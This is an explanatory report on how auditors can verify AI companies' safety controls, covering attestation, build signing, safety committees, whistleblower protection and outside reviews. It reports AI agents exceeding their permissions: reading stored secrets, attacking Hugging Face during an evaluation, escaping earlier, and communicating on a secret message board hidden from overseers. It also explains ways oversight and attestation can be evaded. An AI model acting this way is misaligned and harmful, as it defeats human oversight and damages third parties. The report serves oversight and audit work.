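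AgentBound issues the receipt when it finishes evaluating a request, before the action takes place. A signed decision therefore doesn't establish that the action happened, or that every action was checked, as *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) notes. Kaul and colleagues' example receipt also doesn't include a time, campaign budget or result. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes receipts from the party that receives the action, such as the bank for a payment. An auditor could match the bank's receipt with the gate's to compare what the gate allowed with what the agent did.

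Kaul and colleagues have specified a benchmark for AgentBound but have not yet reported results. They also assume that nobody steals the signing keys and that no agent can reach an outside system without going through AgentBound. The assumption about keys is hard to meet, given that OpenAI's agents read the company's stored secrets in July.

### Signed builds

Someone who can replace the gate's software can make it sign anything, so an auditor also needs evidence of which program was running. Signed builds, like those behind Google's approval gate, provide part of that evidence because the build service signs a statement linking the source code to the hash of the finished program.

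The auditor can then check that the program on the company's server matches the hash in the statement. This connects the program to source code that people can read, but only if the build service is trustworthy. It doesn't show that the source code is correct, or that the server is running this file.

### Remote attestation

Remote attestation addresses the question of what is running. It uses a chip that can isolate a program in an *enclave*, an area whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the cloud company can't read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the mechanism in detail. Applied to a policy gate, it works like this:

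1. The chip's maker builds secret numbers into the chip, which uses them to derive a signing key. The maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control. These hashes are called measurements.
3. The auditor sends the enclave a random number.
4. The chip signs a report that contains the measurements and the random number.
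5. The auditor checks the signature against the maker's certificate, uses the random number to rule out an old report, and compares the measurements with those of the approved gate.

If everything matches, the auditor has good evidence that a genuine chip started the approved gate. But the attestation would still be valid if the payment limit were too high, if the agent could pay without using the gate, or if someone had given the gate a forged invoice.

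The measurements may also cover only the software as it was at startup. Trask and colleagues describe an enclave that accepts remote logins, which could let an administrator change the code after the chip signs its report. The approved software therefore has to exclude such features, and someone has to read its code to check that it does.

Attestation suits a policy gate much better than an AI agent. Attesting a program amounts to attesting its behaviour if the program is fixed and always gives the same response to the same input, but according to *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), agents don't meet that condition. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) therefore proposes attesting whether an agent's observed actions stayed within the limits of its job, not only which code it ran.

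*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) shows that an AI agent's answer can carry a valid attestation and still be unsafe. The researchers ran an agent inside an Amazon enclave with a guardrail, a filter that checks the agent's inputs and answers. They attached to each answer an attestation that the guardrail had run. Their checks detected all 210 simulated attempts to alter the guardrail, the attestation or the answer. But one guardrail they used, Llama Guard 3, missed 46% of the unsafe examples in their test. Jin and colleagues say that nobody should advertise their method as proof of safety.

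The enclave made the guardrails and the agent's responses 25% to 38% slower, and each attestation took another tenth of a second. It cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a small ordinary server, mainly because it needed a machine with much more memory.

### Attested audits

Enclaves can also run the audit itself. This is useful when a developer won't hand over a model and an auditor won't reveal the test questions because the developer could train on them.

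Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype for this. The developer and the auditor each check the enclave's attestation. The developer then sends the enclave the encrypted model, and the auditor sends it the encrypted tests. The enclave runs the tests and publishes the score with an attestation that links the score to hashes of the model and the tests. In their design, a customer can later receive an attestation with each answer, showing that the answer came from the model with that score. Such evidence could have settled the dispute over which version of Gemini was behind Google's Deep Think update.

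The prototype ran three standard benchmarks on a small Llama model in an Amazon enclave without a graphics processor (GPU). It was more than 100 times slower than a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues report that it cost 21.7 times as much, but their prices of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens for the enclave and $0.12 for the GPU imply about 48 times. The 21.7 figure matches the price for an ordinary processor without an enclave, which was $2.61. The model also had to be compressed to fit, and it scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version on a GPU. An attestation can show that the compressed copy came from the original, but not that the two behave alike.

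GPUs with enclaves remove most of this overhead. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports an overhead below 7% for a model of about the same size and close to zero for a much larger one.

In November 2026, Trask and colleagues reported the first test, as far as they knew, to keep both a company's commercial model and another organisation's test questions secret in this way. They ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private questions from MLCommons, an industry group that produces benchmarks, and from Singapore's AI safety institute. A pilot in 2024 had used only GPT-2, a very old model, and five rows of data. The new test ran in an enclave on an NVIDIA H100, and the researchers cite 2023 work that put the overhead on that chip below 5%.

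Flash Lite is a small model from 2025. The largest models need many GPUs at once, and when Schnabl and colleagues wrote, GPU enclaves could not span several chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's newer Blackwell systems also encrypt the links between GPUs, so this obstacle may be disappearing.

The trust assumptions deserve more scrutiny than the speed. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud company would have to collude with a chip maker to break the protection. But in their test, Google both owned the model and ran the cloud, so the company with the most to gain from seeing the questions had physical control of the machines. According to the survey, enclaves aren't designed to withstand a physical attacker. There is no sign that Google tried to break the protection, but the same test on another company's cloud would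 be better evidence.

Attestation can also apply to audits of secret source code. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) uses one enclave to certify which program the source code produces and another to certify how the code performed in automated tests. Comparing the hashes links the test results to the running program without revealing the code. The prototype attested a scan of Python code for security flaws.

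Imamura acknowledges that a developer could run many audits and publish only the favourable ones. If a poor system passes an unreliable test 10% of the time, 20 attempts give it an 88% chance of at least one genuine, attested pass. Imamura therefore advises whoever relies on the audit to specify the tests. They should also fix the number of attempts.

### Who verifies the verifier

Each of these checks depends on other software. The program that examines an attestation may be faulty or malicious, a risk that *TrustMee* (2026) tries to contain. An auditor who uses a checking tool from the audited company is partly trusting that company. The enclaves that build and test secret code raise the same difficulty, so Imamura requires their software to be open to inspection. Otherwise, people would have to trust whoever supplied it.

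In a *reproducible build*, the same source code always produces exactly the same program, so anyone can rebuild it and compare hashes. Without one, the auditor of a policy gate may learn from an attestation that some fixed program is running, but not which source code it came from. Trask and colleagues point out that a single honest person who rebuilds the program and gets a different hash can expose a substitution. This only works if someone does the rebuild, so the auditor should ask who rebuilt the current version and whether the company pays them.

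Reproduction doesn't find mistakes in the source code, because every rebuild will contain them. It can also miss a tampered compiler (the tool that turns source code into a program) if everyone uses the same one.

AMD and Intel keep the chip's own code closed, unlike the software above it, which people can rebuild. Trask and colleagues accept that users have to trust the maker for this code. They argue that the risk is limited because every customer gets the same code, so a cloud operator can't use it to target a particular customer, and because a verifier can reject outdated versions. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several makers' hardware so that people can choose which attestation to trust. But a flaw in any one of those systems could then leak the model or the questions, so repeating an audit suits a policy gate with public code much better than a secret model.

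## Whether internal overseers are independent of management

A signed log can show that a safety committee approved a model before release. To find out whether the committee could have refused, an auditor has to look at who chooses its members, who pays them and how they learn what the company is doing. Most of this evidence is in bylaws, contracts and minutes.

### Six questions and the documents that answer them

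| Question | Evidence | A bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the overseer? | Bylaws, share rights, minutes of recent appointments | The chief executive can remove a member without giving a reason |
| Who sets its budget and pay? | Budget approvals, contracts, bonus terms, equity holdings | Members own shares that will rise if the launch goes ahead |
| Does it get information without asking management? | System permissions, login records, papers for each meeting | Members see only slides from the team that wants the release |
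| Can it stop a release? | Its charter, and a drill with the release software | It can only recommend a delay |
| Can it speak to outsiders? | Confidentiality agreements, past letters to regulators | It needs the company's permission to contact a regulator |
| Has it ever refused, and did the company obey? | Minutes, deployment logs, interviews | The release went ahead, or the members who objected soon left |

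The documents show the formal arrangements, which can differ from practice. The bylaws might let only the board remove a member, while the minutes show that the chief executive proposed every candidate for five years. Members might have accounts on the evaluation database that nobody has used since spring, according to the login records. Interviews are most useful for learning about refusals, because the minutes won't show that a member dropped an objection after a manager spoke to them privately. The auditor should also talk to former members, who have less to lose by being frank, though some will have a grievance.

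A good answer to one question doesn't make up for a bad answer to another. A committee with an absolute veto can't use it against a danger it never hears about. *Modular Legal Personhood for AI Use Cases* (2026), which proposes giving each use of AI its own legal unit, similarly argues that legal separation achieves little if the unit lacks the staff, records and authority to correct problems.

### Why a record without refusals is ambiguous

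Suppose an independent committee would refuse one release in five, and a captive committee only one in 50. The chance of eight approvals in a row is 0.8^8, or 17%, for the independent committee and 0.98^8, or 85%, for the captive one. Eight approvals in a row would then be evidence that the committee is captive, because a captive committee would be about five times as likely to produce them.

But managers who expect a refusal will often fix the problem before they ask. If this lowers the independent committee's refusal rate to one in 20, its chance of eight straight approvals rises to 66%. That record is then only 1.3 times as likely from a captive committee as from an independent one, which is almost no evidence of capture. These refusal rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

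An auditor can learn more from what happened before each vote. If members' questions led management to withdraw a proposal, postpone it or strengthen the safeguards, the committee had influence that the final tally does not show. An auditor could find much of that influence by comparing the first draft of each safeguards report with the version members approved.

A refusal isn't conclusive either. Delaying a model by two weeks costs the company nothing if engineers needed those weeks anyway.

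### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. The nonprofit that controlled the business kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object, in return for commitments set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

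Several commitments concern the Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors chaired by Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter. It belongs to the nonprofit's board, not the corporation's. It can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The corporation also had to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. On paper, the committee is much stronger than OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, which leadership can overrule.

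The scope of that right is unclear. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of critics that includes staff of Encode, points out that OpenAI has published neither the contract nor its interpretation of "safety and security". The committee's explicit power is to halt releases, so outsiders can't tell whether it could have stopped the July tests in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

#### Its record

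In May 2026, Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. He said its requests for more data before the final review had caused delays on many other occasions, and that there had been no pushback. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the transcript, rates OpenAI as compliant on this commitment.

Sworn testimony is better evidence than a press statement, and a count of refusals would miss influence such as the informal delays. But the coalition notes that the public lacks details of when and why the committee used its powers. An auditor could compare each request with the deployment logs and the launch schedule. If OpenAI held back a finished model that already had a launch date, that would be strong evidence that the committee can refuse.

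#### Its members and their ties

Nine of the 11 directors of OpenAI's nonprofit also sit on the corporation's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year after the restructuring. One of the nine is Sam Altman, the chief executive. The committee's authority comes from a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024, so most of the people who could change the resolution also have duties to the corporation.

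Both attorneys general asked for a second director who, like Kolter, would serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, and he also joined the safety committee. Christiano helped develop a central method for training language models at OpenAI, left in 2021 and later founded a research centre on AI risk. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Choosing someone who says this publicly is some evidence that OpenAI will tolerate dissent on the committee, though he has only one of several votes.

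The California text calls for a "current" nonprofit director, and Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed it. The Delaware text does not include that word. Even the critics' report card accepts that his appointment met the requirement, but an auditor should ask California's Attorney General why the word was included.

Directors' business interests are harder to assess. The report card lists a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, hold equity. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, runs a company that partners with OpenAI. The agreement requires a majority of the corporation's directors to be independent, but lets the corporation's own board decide which relationships could compromise a director's judgment. Every director except Altman passes the narrow test of not being an employee. An auditor would want a list of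 each director's holdings and a record of who recused themselves from which votes. A financial tie makes a director's favourable vote weaker evidence, even though it doesn't prove that the director voted for money.

#### Information, staff and outside contact

Kolter may attend all meetings of the corporation's board and its committees, and receives all the information its directors regularly get, plus anything else they receive about safety and security. This stops management from hiding from him what it tells the directors, but it doesn't help when they are uninformed too. OpenAI's leaders for detection and response didn't know in early July that agents had been using a secret message board, so Kolter would probably not have learned of it from the directors' papers. Direct access to incident tickets and monitoring alerts would be more useful.

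OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Nobody has said publicly whether the committee knew about the earlier escapes. TechCrunch reported in September that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents. OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his view of the company's approach to safety since then.

The agreement gives the nonprofit surprisingly strong rights to resources. The corporation must provide the staff and services the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board decides any disagreement. Yet Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the corporation. Taylor testified that the corporation "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety researchers, so he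 may only have meant that the nonprofit doesn't do research. An auditor could settle this by asking for the committee's staff list and every request for resources it has made.

The committee also has no guaranteed channel to the attorneys general. The Californian agreement provides for regular meetings with the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee and with senior members of the corporation, but doesn't mention the safety committee. It doesn't forbid contact, so Kolter could presumably write to the Attorney General. He may need to ask OpenAI's lawyers first, but the documents that determine this aren't public.

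The agreement requires that California receive advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but it doesn't expressly require the state's consent. OpenAI stated in the agreement that the committee "will continue to have" the power to halt releases, and it accepted the jurisdiction of a San Francisco court over disputes. The Attorney General could therefore sue if OpenAI took that power away. This makes the committee harder to weaken than an ordinary board committee, which the board can change without telling anyone.

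### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses directors rather than reviewing models before release. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, says the Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board's "authorized members" through a special class of stock, Class T.

Some authorized seats may be empty. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), the Trust controlled four of the board's seven seats in early October 2026, but one of the four was vacant. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by stockholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The Trust therefore controlled a majority of seats, but its directors were only half of those voting. Filling the vacancy would restore the majority, so an auditor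 should ask how long the seat had been empty and why.

Directors whom the Trust elects aren't its delegates. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to balance stockholders' financial interests against its public benefit purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. OpenAI's directors must disregard stockholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security matters. This rule is stricter as written, but nobody can observe a director's motives, so an auditor could check only whether minutes and briefing papers for safety decisions discuss revenue or launch dates.

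#### Who the trustees are

The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so management does not control the appointments. The filing describes them as financially disinterested. An auditor would check this by examining the holdings of the trustees and their families. The auditor would also find out who pays for the Trust's lawyers and any staff, because trustees without shares could still depend on the company for expert help.

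Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says that the trustees have backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, named the four then serving:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs a global health organisation
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
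- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist

The Trust's fifth seat was empty. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that the Trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The Trust's membership supports that view, so the trustees may need outside help to judge a technical report.

Anthropic has let the Trust request external review of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, which gives it influence over safety reviews. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the Trust is also entitled to advance notice of certain major board actions. This gives the trustees time to object, but not a veto. To stop a release against management's wishes, they would have to persuade the board or replace directors, and the release may happen before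 they can do either. Because the trustees have no veto, the Trust's refusals are hard to count. An auditor would have to ask whether it has ever removed a director, elected one whom management opposed, or used the possibility of doing either to change a decision.

#### Who can change its powers

The main criticism of the Trust is that stockholders can change it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* collected the evidence, including Anthropic's own statement that large enough majorities of stockholders can alter the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Lawyers who wrote about the arrangement called this power "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees' actions. There is a reasonable case for a failsafe, because trustees who choose their own successors otherwise answer to almost nobody.

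The trust agreement is not public. After finding no provision in the company's charter that lets other stockholders override the Trust, loops inferred that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement. An auditor with the agreement and the list of shareholders could find the smallest group able to change the Trust, just as an auditor of a release gate looks for the smallest number of people who could bypass it.

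The public offering changes who might be in that group. The seven co-founders will jointly own a share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters other than the Trust's directors. Other employees will receive Class E stock, which votes only on limited matters. Mowshowitz, who read the full filing, concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If so, the people the Trust oversees can remove its powers by acting together. That is still better than letting the founders do it alone, because employees might side with the trustees. The founders' share lapses once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of them for 90 days, but the Trust's share has no expiry date.

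### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

Part-time directors and trustees depend on employees to test models and report the results. OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and given its work to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biology and cybersecurity. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the company called this streamlining, ahead of an expected public share sale. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the team for about five months, moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

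OpenAI denies disbanding the team. It told TNW that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for the work, so the disagreement may be mostly about whether that arrangement still counts as a team.

A good argument for the change is that people who work beside a model's engineers may notice problems sooner than a central group that waits for reports. But they may find it harder to give an unwelcome rating to a project their colleagues want to ship. If the leaders do report to Jain, their independence depends largely on whom Jain reports to, since OpenAI moved its safety work back into its research organisation in July.

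An auditor could compare OpenAI's organisation before and after July. Each assessment the *Preparedness Framework* requires should still have someone assigned to it, with the time and computing power to do it properly. If nobody is assigned to an assessment, that control has lapsed, regardless of the team's name. The auditor would also check who sets the assessor's bonus and whether anybody can edit a rating before it reaches the safety committee.

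The reorganisation alone does not show that OpenAI had become less careful, or that the change was related to the Hugging Face attack a few weeks earlier. In August OpenAI slowed work on Astra after finding that it might have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, so somebody could still call for restraint. OpenAI has not said who made that decision. An auditor should find out, because a warning from the reassigned specialists would be better evidence that the new arrangement works than an order from the chief executive.

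### The October 2026 dismissals

Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, by October 2. A week later, after the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the company defended the firings. It said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

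The researchers dispute OpenAI's account. Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he had received no further details. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' behaviour open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both accounts and notes that OpenAI did not give more specific reasons.

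Both sides could be partly right. The researchers might have broken a genuine rule that OpenAI rarely enforces against anyone else. To investigate, an auditor would need:

- the information policy in force on the day of each disclosure
- the messages and files the researchers sent
- OpenAI's agreement with METR, and any instructions to staff about what METR could see
- the investigators' report, and the names of those who decided on dismissal
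- earlier cases in which staff shared similar information with customers, investors or suppliers

The earlier cases are the most revealing. If a sales manager got a warning for sending comparable details to a customer, but a safety researcher lost their job for sending them to METR, the rule alone doesn't explain the difference. If OpenAI dismissed both, its account becomes more credible. There may be too few comparable cases to tell, and even a complete file might not show what the decision-makers privately wanted.

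An auditor can infer from the public record only that OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety, that by Korbak's account at least one dismissal involved contact with an outside evaluator, and that the parties dispute the reason. That isn't enough to determine whether OpenAI retaliated.

The effect on other staff is easier to measure. The researchers wrote that they feared the communications about their dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. A lawful dismissal can have that effect if colleagues don't understand the reason for it. An auditor could compare how many safety concerns employees raised before and after October, and ask METR whether staff had become slower to answer its questions. The auditor should also ask the Safety and Security Committee when it first heard about the case. If the committee learned of the dismissals from the letter, it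 had no chance to check whether management was removing people who gave the committee information.

### Whistleblower protection

Employees can tell overseers what management leaves out, but only if they can do so without losing their jobs. California's SB 53 protects frontier AI developers' employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for a report, or use a contract to prevent one, if the employees have reasonable cause to believe it reveals a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

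The law also protects reports only to certain recipients: the state Attorney General, federal authorities, people with authority over the employee, and colleagues in protected roles who have the power to investigate or correct the problem. Outside evaluators and journalists aren't included, so this part of SB 53 would not protect Korbak's contact with METR in itself, though it might have protected a report of the same facts to the Attorney General. Staff who are unsure whether a report would be protected may decide not to make it.

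In court, an employee has to show that a protected report contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps employees, because the company has most of the documents.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give each person who makes a report monthly updates, and share the reports and responses at least quarterly with all officers and directors except those a report accuses. At OpenAI, Kolter is not a director of the corporation, but his right to the information its directors regularly receive should entitle him to these quarterly disclosures. An auditor could compare what he received with the contents of the channel.

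A written policy is weak evidence that a reporting channel works. The Future of Life Institute found Meta's policies reasonable on paper, but said the company undermined them by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. With the board's consent, an auditor can submit a test report and see whether the updates arrive and whether anyone tries to identify the sender. The number of real reports is as ambiguous as the number of refusals, because a lack of reports could mean that staff have no concerns or that they don't trust the channel. Anonymity is also hard to protect in a small team, where only four people might have known the facts in the report.

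### Internal audit

Internal auditors are employees who test the company's controls throughout the year and report their findings to the board. They could supply much of what OpenAI's safety committee seems to lack. They already have accounts on the company's systems, so they could check releases against approvals every month, attend a stop drill at short notice, and follow up on a repair long after an outside auditor has left.

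Internal overseers' independence depends on whom they report to. If the head of internal audit reports to the finance chief, who also sets the department's budget, management can discourage an inconvenient investigation without forbidding it. Under the PCAOB's standards, outside auditors assessing internal auditors' objectivity consider whether the head of the department has direct access to the board and whether the board oversees decisions about that person's employment. They also consider whether the company keeps internal auditors away from areas where they recently worked. Likewise, an engineer who helped build a release gate shouldn't audit it a few months later.

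OpenAI agreed with California to set up an Audit & Risk Committee made up entirely of independent directors, where internal audit would usually report. Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that this committee exists. The committee would also be part of the corporation, so audits of safety controls should go to the nonprofit's safety committee as well. At Anthropic, the equivalent would be sending them to both the Trust and the board.

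An outside auditor can test the department's independence by comparing its plan for the year with the audits it finished, and by asking who cancelled the rest. The outside auditor can also compare drafts with final reports. If a draft said that a model was released without approval and the final version mentions "an opportunity to improve documentation", the outside auditor should find out who asked for the change. Even in a well-protected department, employees' salaries and careers depend on the company, and they may own its shares.

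## Outside auditors and regulators: access, pay and scope

Outside auditors don't report to the company's managers but usually depend on them for access. Unless the law requires otherwise, the company decides which records the auditors see and how long the auditors stay, and it often pays them. An honest auditor can reach a reassuring conclusion because the company kept the worst records out of scope.

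### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to help readers tell a brief look at one product from a deep investigation of a company. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, they take less for granted and examine the company's decision-making and security as well as its models. The last column below illustrates what each level could mean for the rule that a safety committee must approve the safeguards report before the company releases a High-rated model.

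| Level | Status in January 2026 | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The peak of existing practice, and the recommended baseline for frontier AI | Auditors test whether the safeguards work as the report claims, but take the company's word that the committee approved it |
| AAL-2 | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers | Auditors also read the votes, interview members and compare approvals with deployment logs that the company supplies |
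| AAL-3 | Not yet feasible | Auditors follow every release route continuously, using records that the company can't edit |
| AAL-4 | Not yet feasible | Auditors can also rule out a hidden model or a second set of logs |

AAL-1 was the highest level reached because most outside assessors worked only with public information and public products. Developers that gave more access did so under individually negotiated contracts. The public rarely saw the terms, and developers could strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. An assessor working under such a contract can establish that a model resists certain attacks, but can establish little about the company that chose which model to test and when.

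AAL-2 mostly requires companies to give auditors access to records they already have. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to see governance records, training processes and how a company allocates its computing power, and to interview staff. Companies already show comparable secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict terms. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a tight confidentiality agreement. The paper also suggests having an AI model summarise documents that are too sensitive to share. The auditor should control that model, or at least check samples of its work, because a summary can leave out an important email.

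The two highest levels need techniques and organisations that don't exist yet. At AAL-4, auditors would have to rule out any significant deception by the company. To show that nobody trained an undeclared model, for example, they would need to account for all the company's chips and match the chips' activity to declared work. Hardware attestation can establish which program started on one machine, but accounting for the chips in several data centres requires much more. Brundage and colleagues recommend funding research on this and running early pilots at the leading companies.

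A high level doesn't require auditors to examine everything all the time. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so the paper recommends assessing them in depth periodically. It also recommends extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring of things that can change overnight, such as a model's settings.

Some of the people who wrote the paper work for organisations that could sell or carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. Others work at universities and policy institutes. The connection to potential auditors matters when judging the paper's call for the audit industry to grow rapidly, but the levels are useful regardless of who proposed them.

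### What developers ask assessors to do

The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, lists three kinds of outside assessment in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). They give outsiders very different amounts of evidence.

*Confirmation* means checking the developer's own assessment. Assessors might rerun its tests, ideally concentrating on results that are surprising or close to a threshold. A proper rerun requires a nearly identical version of the model and the original prompts and scoring rules, and even then the scores can differ because models don't always give the same answer. Assessors can also review the method without rerunning anything, for instance by asking whether a biology quiz measures the ability to make a weapon or just general knowledge of microbes. Such a review can expose a badly chosen test but will miss a programming error in a well-chosen one. Finally,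 they can look for weak inferences in the developer's argument from its results to its decision. That would have been the most useful check on GPT-5.3-Codex, because OpenAI relied on substitute tests to conclude that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

In *robustness* work, assessors choose their own methods, which may include attacking the safeguards. This provides stronger evidence than a rerun of the developer's tests, which would have the same blind spots as the originals. *Supplementation* means lending the developer expertise or staff, for example to design a chemical weapons test that its own staff couldn't. This may make the developer's assessment much better, but the assessors have then helped build the control, so someone else should audit it.

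The Forum wants developers to use outside assessors "where appropriate", at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. It says outside assessments complement internal safety processes and don't replace them. There are decent reasons for this caution. Internal teams know their systems far better, few outside organisations can do such work securely, and without technical standards it is hard to compare different assessors' results. But this approach lets the developer decide whether to have an outside assessment at all, and developers with something to hide are the least likely to choose one.

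The Forum's report also leaves out regulatory compliance assessments and broader auditing. A developer could therefore commission all three kinds of work the report covers and still have no outside evidence that its safety committee approved any release.

### Compliance reviews

In a *third-party compliance review*, an independent outsider assesses whether an AI company is following its own safety framework. The company decides in advance what the reviewer may read and publish. The prospect of a review can make staff more careful. The review itself can also give directors information that management hasn't, or reassure customers who can't check for themselves.

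The word "review" covers a wide range, however. For the release rule, a company might choose anything between these two versions:

| Choice | Undemanding version | Demanding version |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A consultancy that management picks | A team with audit and AI expertise that independent directors pick |
| Evidence | The written policy and a few interviews | Votes, deployment logs, raw test scores and interviews that the reviewer requests |
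| Judgement | "Compliant" or "not compliant" | A finding for each duty, with reasons and any dispute over its wording |
| Publication | A sentence saying that a review took place | Every deviation, with dangerous technical details removed |
| Consequence | Recommendations to management | No further High-rated release until directors accept a correction |
| Timing | Once a year | Once a year, and after a serious incident or a change to the framework |

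The company could truthfully say under either version that an outsider had reviewed its compliance. A reader who knows nothing more should assume the undemanding version.

Giving reviewers extensive access and publishing what they find has drawbacks. A copy of the raw cybersecurity results would show what the model can attack, so the company may reasonably insist that reviewers read them on its premises. Engineers lose time answering questions, which is a greater burden for a small developer than a large one. Publishing a deviation can also damage the company's reputation, even if it fixed the problem the same day. Other industries have ways to limit these problems, but the damage to reputation is hard to address while reviews are voluntary, because a company that publishes two deviations looks worse than a rival that never checked for any. Requiring all developers to publish would remove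 that disadvantage.

A compliance review measures a company against its own framework. If the framework requires nothing before internal testing, the reviewer can report full compliance even after a disaster in a test. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to evaluate a company's practices against regulations and industry best practice as well as its own policies.

### METR and Redwood's review at OpenAI

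The best-documented recent example of outside access followed an intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents during an evaluation in July 2026. OpenAI asked two AI safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. The resulting 91-page report appeared on August 26.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explain the terms of their investigation unusually clearly. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, though they had planned on two. According to a passage of the report that a reader quotes on its LessWrong page, OpenAI invited them back twice to review more data and run more experiments, because the data behind earlier drafts had limitations. The invitations are to OpenAI's credit, but they also mean that the first visit hadn't given the investigators what they needed, and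 that they could return only because OpenAI let them.

OpenAI also set the period. Greenblatt (2026), writing the next day, described July 7–13 as the period that OpenAI "defined as in-scope for this incident". Redwood's web page for the report lists the scope as June 26 to July 13, so the investigators may have considered some earlier material. Wijk and colleagues write in the full report that they focused "mostly" on the shorter period.

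The same report lists what was out of scope:

- the earlier incidents during training
- the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure
- OpenAI's investigation process
- OpenAI's planned repairs

The investigators were well placed to explain what the agents did in the week of the attack. Because of these exclusions, though, they could not assess whether OpenAI's staff should have stopped the work after the warning in late May, whether the company investigated itself properly afterwards, or whether its new controls would work. They examined one group of agents' behaviour in depth, but had little of the company-wide perspective that Brundage and colleagues call for at AAL-2.

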